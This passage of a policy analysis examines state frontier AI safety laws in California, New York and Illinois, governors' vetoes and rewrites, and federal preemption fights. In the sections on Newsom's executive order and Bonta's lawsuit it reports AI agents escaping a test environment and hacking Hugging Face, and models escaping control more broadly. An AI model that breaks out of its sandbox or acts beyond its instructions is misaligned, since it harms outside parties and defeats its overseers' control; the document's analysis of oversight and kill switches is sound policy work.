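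In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The commitment in the memorandum is weaker because it is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission, so OpenAI could argue for leaving if a move would serve either. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a move.

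The memorandum also shows that officials thought they were protecting thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic impact, which it credits to OpenAI. That is about one dollar in every 4,000 of the state's roughly $4 trillion economy. OpenAI presumably mattered more to the state government for its future tax revenue and prestige than for the jobs it already provided.

Bonta did obtain a safety commitment from OpenAI, which agreed that a committee of its nonprofit board would keep the authority to halt a model's release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. SB 53 has no comparable provision. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the commitment binds no other developer. The memorandum also states that it does not affect either party's rights in other cases, a clause that became useful to Bonta the following year.

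### Two laws on outside auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that create part of the missing system of independent checks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton in the East Bay, sets up a process for the state to certify independent verification organizations, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported.

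SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for the organizations that assess AI companies by January 1, 2028, covering technical expertise and conflicts of interest. A company may pay the organization that assesses it at normal market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

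No company has to hire one of these organizations. The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary". SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, so California had weaker audit requirements in September 2026 than it would have had without the veto.

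Senate opposition to the bill disappeared as legislators weakened it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 to 7. The version that the California Assembly was still analyzing in July 2026 would have created a new state commission on AI safety. After the Assembly replaced the commission with an existing agency, the Senate approved the result by 37 to 0. Because the framework was voluntary, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for a mandatory one.

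AB 1405 passed less easily, although it too requires little of developers. Sixty-two Assembly members voted for it in June 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025), and two Senate policy committees then approved it by 11 to 1 and 11 to 2. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, held it instead of sending it to the floor. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group for software companies, had written to the committee two weeks earlier to oppose the bill. But the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the program would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, which could by itself have made the committee hesitate. The bill became law a year later.

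This is the only case here in which a committee, rather than the governor, stopped an AI oversight bill. It only slightly weakens the prediction that home-state chambers will pass safety bills, because the bill passed after a one-year delay. Tallies of floor votes would not include it.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. Its opening paragraphs repeat the familiar statistic, now given as "32 of the top 50 private AI companies in the world". In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had cited the number before refusing to regulate, but in the order he uses it to support the claim that growth and regulation are "fully compatible". The figure can hardly prove that claim, since it predates SB 53 and would not show whether any companies had left since. Newsom's use of the same statistic for opposite decisions suggests that it had little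 influence on either.

The order's practical effect is modest. It moves the deadline for SB 813's application rules and criteria forward by eight months, to May 1, 2027, and sets one of December 1, 2027, for the auditor registry. It then asks the Government Operations Agency to report by November 16 on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' offices for regular audits
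- requiring outside verification of the safety plans and risk reports that developers already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organization would test regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent cases of models escaping control

The kill switch is essentially SB 1047's full shutdown requirement with an outside test added. Kuang (2026), in the CalMatters report *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. But the order only asked for advice. A governor cannot use an executive order to impose a duty on private companies that the statute doesn't contain, so developers had the same obligations on September 19 as on September 17.

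The change in incident reporting is a response to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the attack appears to have injured nobody, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the exception for deceptive models applied. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident would probably have covered it, since the agents were acting outside their instructions after a serious failure of the controls around them.

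A kill switch might have done less than its supporters imply, because a company can't shut down agents it doesn't know are misbehaving. According to Bonta's later lawsuit, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Monitoring and prompt reporting would have mattered more.

### The lawsuit and the November recommendations

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and because the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Johnson (2026) reported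 in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Pusateri's list of the steps OpenAI had taken since July, including technical reports and stronger safeguards. His reply has some merit, because other developers' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, but it does not address the narrower charge that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its own models.

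Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, but SB 53 provides only a capped penalty. The complaint's caption instead cites California's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which provide stronger remedies. SB 53 could still play a part, because unfair competition suits can rest on violations of other statutes. New York's attorney general similarly relied on a 1921 fraud law against Wall Street.

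OpenAI's promise to stay in California now matters legally in a way that few people discussed when it signed. Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, did in its internal tests. If OpenAI had moved its headquarters and research to Texas, California could still claim that its residents were in danger, but the state would have a weaker connection to the conduct. Mississippi's attorney general had to fight his own governor to keep suing tobacco companies, whereas Newsom proposed tougher rules himself two days after Bonta sued.

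Those proposals appeared on November 18. Newsom's panel had four outside advisers: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI and law; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (California Governor's Office, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

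The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more powerful AI without human input. Developers would have to report critical incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. The panel also wants whistleblower protections to cover contractors and former employees.

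The recommendations match or exceed SB 1047's requirements on nearly every point where SB 53 was weaker. SB 1047 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and left the decision to shut down a model to the developer or a court. Newsom vetoed that bill, which applied "stringent standards" to large models, but was now promoting a plan that would let officials shut them down.

The panel also addressed a weakness in SB 813. Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. Wall Street's stock analysts had a similar conflict of interest before the 2003 settlement.

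None of this is law. Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat, will succeed Newsom in January 2027. In September neither Becerra nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's guidelines, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra promised early legislation on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reported. These are two of the main proposals, but he didn't mention mandatory audits or limits on self-improving AI, which could burden developers more because audits recur and a cap could slow their research.

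AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature instead of waiting for Becerra, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Why the governor changed course

Between 2024 and 2025, the bill changed far more than Newsom's position did. He vetoed a bill that could keep a model off the market and signed one that required documents. His stated reason for signing was that his experts had supplied the evidence he found lacking in 2024. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the industry could tolerate SB 53. His position did change between 2025 and 2026, when he began to promote the kind of duties he had rejected.

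The security incidents are the best-supported cause of the second move. The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. It came two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and one of its four questions is about incidents of that kind. Newsom's record on cryptocurrency also supports this explanation. He vetoed a licensing bill shortly before the exchange FTX collapsed and signed a similar one the next year. In terms of the earlier worked example, a visible failure leads a governor to give more weight to the public's benefit from a safety law.

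The incidents are only part of the explanation, however. Newsom had already accepted in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a cap on self-improving AI goes well beyond preventing another hack.

The order also notes that some company leaders had asked for stricter regulation and slower development. Such requests make it harder to believe that a company would leave California over new rules, which makes signing them less politically risky. But asking for regulation in general does not imply support for a Californian kill switch. When the recommendations appeared, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 expert report, welcomed their progress on independent evaluation. The companies' change of tone probably made Newsom's move easier without causing it.

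The most popular suspicion is that Newsom acted out of presidential ambition. Many people expect him to run, and he promoted the recommendations in Washington as a model for legislation while attacking President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. A governor worries about the state's tax revenue, but a presidential candidate needs voters in other states, who would share a safety law's benefits and lose nothing if a developer left San Francisco. If ambition was the cause, the industry's location still mattered, because Newsom's incentives changed as he sought support outside California. In 2024, people already expected him to run, which weakens this explanation. But his coming departure from office is new, and so is the public's alarm, which gave a candidate something to gain.

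Federal inaction is the weakest of the four explanations. In the order, Newsom blames the president and congressional leaders for a "failure of leadership", but Congress had passed no frontier safety law by September 2024 either, and he had already named that in his veto message as a possible reason for California to act alone. The executive branch did change. In 2024 Newsom could point to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security guidance, while by late 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. This made a state law more useful to Newsom as a political contrast, a motive that is hard to separate from ambition.

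It is hard to choose among these accounts because Newsom has so far risked little by taking his new position. The two laws he signed require nothing of developers, and a departing governor risks almost nothing by making recommendations. Becerra's choice will be more informative if the legislature sends him a bill with mandatory audits and a shutdown power. He will be responsible for California's budget for at least four years, with the developers still based there, and Newsom's presidential prospects couldn't explain a decision by Becerra to sign. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7 and can introduce such a bill that day.

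## New York, Illinois and states without frontier developers

Newsom made all his decisions in the state where most frontier developers have their headquarters, so California's record can't show what a governor elsewhere would have done. New York and Illinois allow a comparison. As in California, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and the legislature passed a frontier safety bill, but no frontier developer has its headquarters in either state. The industry has a larger presence in New York than in Illinois. Google, Meta and OpenAI have offices in New York City, and Google also has a large office in Chicago.

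If governors protect developers because the developers are local, Newsom should have resisted frontier safety laws most, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York less, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois not at all, which is roughly what happened. But Illinois acted last, after most of the bargaining over such laws was finished, and governors have also resisted AI bills in states with no frontier developer.

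### The bill New York passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both New York City Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that both chambers passed on June 12, 2025 (New York State Senate, 2025) was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed than to the one he would soon sign. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could have sought court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

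The legislature had already dropped some stricter provisions. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill required annual outside audits and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. Legislators dropped it before they voted in June and before the governor had any say.

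NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, two industry groups, lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. By November they were pressing Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

### Hochul's rewrite

In December, Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who described the message as "Take it or leave it." Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders refused to accept a copy of California's law, so a veto looked likely unless Hochul changed her position. Both sides gave ground, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed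 chapter amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
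| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incidents to report | Events that show a higher risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was the legislators' main success. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if the developer isn't certain. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators also won more detailed safety plans and a new office to oversee AI developers. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country".

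The faster deadline has limited effect because it applies to the same short list of incidents as SB 53. The June version defined incidents almost as broadly as SB 1047 had, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The final text would have required a report only under SB 53's narrow exception for deceptive models.

Hochul's rewrite also made the law stricter in places. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of at least 100. It also adopts two SB 53 requirements that were not in the June version, a report on each new model and summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but they would face no fine under the act for failing to do so, because its penalties apply only to large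 developers.

Critics said the new revenue threshold would exempt Chinese companies. One of Lapowsky's sources said it "let China off the hook", because the June version had a special rule for distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. The rule covered those that cost more than $5 million to train, and its supporters had the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind. But the June version applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so DeepSeek might have been exempt from it too. Alibaba, which also trains large models, has far more than $500 million in revenue. The threshold makes a clearer difference for American startups that have raised billions from investors but sell little.

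### Why Hochul resisted

In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This was a fair criticism of the rules on safety plans, whose contents the June version described in five general clauses. The final text lists ten subjects that a company must address. But a lack of detail doesn't explain why she cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, or why she removed the ban on unsafe releases instead of defining it more precisely.

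Hochul faced an election in 2026. The American Prospect reported that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores had also held one for her, which raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. A super PAC had just begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul's spokesperson said donations don't affect her decisions. The rewrite reportedly went further than Tech:NYC had asked, so money alone doesn't explain its details. During negotiations, the group had preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53.

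None of this involved a frontier developer threatening to leave New York, which would have made little sense because those companies are based elsewhere. Hochul seems to have cared more about the state's standing as a place for technology companies. On signing the law, she called it a benchmark shared by "the country's leading tech states", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. A governor can therefore hold back regulation on behalf of an industry she hopes to attract, as the governors of South Dakota and Delaware did when they courted credit card issuers.

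President Trump's order against state AI laws, issued eight days earlier, gave Hochul a reason to sign a bill, because a veto would have put her on his side of the argument. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

Lapowsky's source thought signing Hochul's draft would differ little from vetoing the bill, because developers already had the same duties in California. The draft would have added little beyond letting New York's attorney general punish violators too. The final law goes further, with its 72-hour deadline and a new office that can require more reporting without new legislation. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's cryptocurrency license. But the governor appoints the department's superintendent, so Hochul kept some control over how strict the law becomes.

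### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, met almost no resistance from elected officials. Its sponsors, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, are Democrats from Chicago's northern suburbs. In May 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Democrats held 40 Senate seats and 78 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted yes.

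On the evening the House passed the bill, Pritzker said he looked forward to signing it, and he signed it on July 6. The Illinois constitution would have let him send it back with specific changes, a more direct power than Hochul had, but he did not do so. At the signing, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

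From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the act's requirements for safety plans and model reports. No other state requires such an audit. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents but may have to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

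The audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, not whether its models are safe. A company with a vague plan could pass easily, although the published report might make the vagueness embarrassing. The company also chooses its auditor, which leaves in place the "soft pressure" that a METR employee described to California's senators. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after. If each missed year counts as one violation, a developer that ignored the requirement for five years would owe at most $13 million.

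OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits but included a release ban and much larger penalties. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that SB 315 would "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. As Stigler would have pointed out, a company that already pays for outside evaluation loses little if its rivals must do the same, but a law supported for that reason can still be useful.

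The opposition came mainly from trade groups. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the day of the House vote. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, warned that the bill "would force companies to expose sensitive systems". The rules on reading documents at the company's premises partly address this concern. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. That objection is harder to answer because such standards barely exist. Legislators relied on evidence that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Other changes addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

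### Three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
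| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Safety plans required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The three laws share much of their wording. New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". Illinois legislators took the 72-hour deadline and the higher penalty for repeat violations from New York. They also took its requirement that developers register with the state and pay for the law's administration, which avoids the budget problem that delayed California's auditor registry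 for a year. But for safety plans they used California's softer wording, under which a company describes how it "approaches" risks, rather than New York's, which requires detail on how the company "handles" them.

Companies will probably follow the strictest version of each rule. A developer that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. It also has no reason to commission a separate audit for each state, and anyone can read the report that Illinois makes it publish. Californians will therefore benefit from an audit requirement that their own state has rejected twice, once through Newsom's veto and once when, according to CSIS, legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. This reverses the California effect, because a rule that began in a state without frontier developers will apply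 to companies in San Francisco.

Illinois also has a large enough market to enforce such a rule. It has about 12.5 million people, so a developer facing the $100 million safety-law cost from the earlier example would stay if it earned more than $8 per resident there. An audit should cost far less than $100 million.

The shared template also carries California's compromises to other states. SB 53 had been through a veto, an expert panel and industry lobbying before Hochul proposed copying it. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued in December 2025 that matching California would create a "national standard". Illinois legislators wanted the same thing partly "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. No state has restored the release ban or the shutdown rule from SB 1047. The developers' location may therefore have influenced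 New York and Illinois indirectly, because the terms developers could accept in Sacramento became the starting point elsewhere.

Bores and Gounardes had wanted SB 53 to be the minimum, and Illinois showed that it could be. But even Illinois legislators added only one major duty to the template and left the rest close to what companies already had to do.

### Brakes on broader AI bills

In three other states, governors resisted AI regulation even though no frontier developer was based there. The bills were meant mainly to prevent discrimination, not catastrophes, and covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment.

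Virginia's Democratic legislature passed such a bill in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, arguing that it would discourage investment and job creation and burden small companies. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats, far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so he had an AI-related industry to protect, but the bill would have regulated decisions about people and changed little about how data centers operate.

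Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, opposed a broad AI bill supported mostly by legislators from his own party. The state Senate passed the bill, by Senator James Maroney, in 2024 and again in 2025. Lamont worried that it would stifle innovation and that the state was acting too early, and he threatened a veto. The House did not vote on the bill in either year, so he stopped it twice without vetoing it. Connecticut seems to have had some form of AI law by May 2026, so his threats may have delayed regulation more than they prevented it.

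In Colorado the legislature shared responsibility for the delay. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the country's first broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on revisions, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the law to June 30, 2026. They took it up again in 2026 before that date.

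These bills spread their costs more widely than a frontier safety law does, because they impose duties on businesses that use AI systems, such as banks, hospitals, landlords and employers, as well as on the companies that build them. Every state has thousands of these businesses, and every legislative district has some. In Wilson's terms, both sides can organize, so the fight is closer to interest-group politics. Lamont and Polis could hear complaints from local companies whether or not their states had a frontier developer.

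The distinction makes the three cases weaker evidence about frontier laws, but it also helps explain the outcome in Illinois. SB 315 imposes no duty on Illinois hospitals or banks. It covers perhaps a handful of companies, all based elsewhere, so Pritzker risked disappointing almost no one in the state.

| Bill | Who has duties | Frontier developers based in the state | What the governor did |
|---|---|---|---|
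| California SB 1047, 2024 | Frontier developers and large computing providers | Yes | Vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers | Yes | Signed it |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier developers | No | Signed it in exchange for a rewrite |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Frontier developers | No | Signed it unchanged |
| Virginia's high-risk AI bill, 2025 | Builders and users of high-risk AI | No | Vetoed it |
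| Connecticut's AI bills, 2024 and 2025 | Builders and users of high-risk AI | No | Threatened vetoes |
| Colorado's AI act, 2024 | Builders and users of high-risk AI | No | Signed it and sought changes |

### Frontier bills that stalled

Frontier bills in other states have not reached a governor. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced one in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS found in June 2026 that the bill would require outside audits, as Illinois does, but was not close to final approval. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, was also at an early stage and would require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

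In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill, which did not become law. Republicans control Utah's government, and a Republican president has more influence over them than over Democrats in Albany or Springfield.

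By December 2026, 47 states had no frontier safety law. Illinois fits the prediction that states without developers would go further, but most such states have not acted. One likely reason is the California effect, in which companies follow California's rules nationwide, so a Michigan legislator could offer voters little more by passing a state law. States have been much readier to act on AI in hiring or on chatbots for children, where California's rules do less for people in other states.

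### What so few cases can show

Hochul's rewrite disproves the claim that governors resist AI bills only in developers' home states, but it is not enough to measure how much more likely they are to do so there. Newsom vetoed one of the two frontier bills that reached him. Two frontier bills reached governors elsewhere, and one governor demanded a rewrite. Adding the three broader bills would make resistance look more common outside California, but those states are well known because their governors interfered. A fair count would also include the AI bills that governors signed without objection.

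Democrats controlled all three states that enacted laws, so party control can't explain the differences between those laws. It may explain why a bill reached the governor, but it doesn't explain well what happened next, since Newsom, Hochul, Lamont and Polis all resisted bills from legislators of their own party. Illinois's law also had broad Republican support, and the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Disclosure rules are therefore less likely to stay confined to Democratic states, unless federal pressure keeps Republican legislators from adopting them.

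Timing is a more serious problem for the comparison. Hochul bargained in late 2025, while Illinois voted in May 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release. Illinois's legislators may have accepted audits because the danger had become easier to picture, rather than because developers are based elsewhere. Later events in California support that reading. After the Hugging Face attack became public in July, too late to influence the Illinois votes, Newsom's panel was by November recommending stricter testing than Illinois requires.

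The bills also influenced one another. Illinois could adopt New York's deadline because New York had already fought for it, and Hochul could replace an entire bill within days because California had a finished text to copy. The three laws are therefore closer to one negotiation that moved from state to state than to three separate experiments. Each governor also faced a different bill. Hochul never had to decide on an audit requirement because legislators had removed it, and Pritzker never faced a ban on unsafe releases.

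A better test would be for nearly the same bill to reach governors of states with and without developers at about the same time. That may happen in 2027 if legislators in California and New York both propose mandatory audits modeled on Illinois's. New York's governor would have no developer headquarters to lose, while Becerra would have most of them in California, and both would know how the companies had responded to the Illinois law.

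## Congress and the White House

California elects 52 of the 435 members of the U.S. House and two of the 100 senators. If all 52 voted against a frontier safety law, its opponents would need 166 more votes to defeat it. In the Senate, where 41 members can block most bills, they would need 39 more. Texas and Washington, the industry's other home states, bring the total to 100 House members and six senators, who disagree with one another about AI. Home-state votes therefore can't explain why Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 2026.

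### Who decides what gets a vote

Party leaders and committee chairs choose which bills reach the floor, and in 2025 and 2026 few of them were Californians. Republicans controlled both chambers, and California had elected 43 Democrats and nine Republicans to the House in 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson is from Louisiana, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, is from South Dakota. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills, and Ted Cruz of Texas chairs its Senate counterpart.

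Jay Obernolte, a Republican from inland Southern California, has led the House effort to write a national AI law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee but neither has a leadership role there.

Congressional leaders showed little urgency even after the summer's security incidents. In September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would cost the country its lead over China. Thune was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but doubted it would gain much support. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal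 ready for a vote. None of the three represents a state with a frontier developer. Maria Cantwell represents one, Washington state, but she opposes a light-touch law and preempting state law with a weak federal standard.

Cantwell's position matters because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats. Republican leaders, who control the calendar, generally want a federal law to preempt state ones, while many Democrats refuse to trade state laws for a weaker federal standard. A bill therefore loses support it needs whether or not it includes preemption. Some conservatives also defend the states. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

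A bill that blocks state AI laws can pass the Senate more easily than one that replaces them with federal rules. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority there, but each provision must affect federal spending or revenue more than incidentally. Congress can use such a bill to deny grants to states that regulate AI, but can't easily use it to create a regulator with audit and shutdown powers.

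President Trump's opposition to AI regulation has had most of its effect before any bill reached him. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Republican leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill he would reject, because overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

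Strictly speaking, this does not make Trump an executive brake on Congress, because no frontier bill has had a floor vote that would show majority support. The term better fits his attempts to stop state laws, because majorities in both chambers of the California, New York and Illinois legislatures had passed those states' laws.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill used a budget process that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. To satisfy the rules of that process, Cruz and other senators rewrote the ban so that a state would have to suspend its AI laws to receive a share of a new $500 million broadband fund.

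Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, which matters to Nashville's music industry. Ted Cruz offered her a five-year ban with exceptions, but she withdrew from the deal, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

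The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the episode shows why an industry concentrated in one state struggles to win preemption. The ban covered AI laws of every kind, so it threatened interests in states with no frontier developer, including a local industry in Tennessee. Even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

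Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea in early December. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US tech policy roundup* describes a similar partisan disagreement over preemption in bills on children's online safety.

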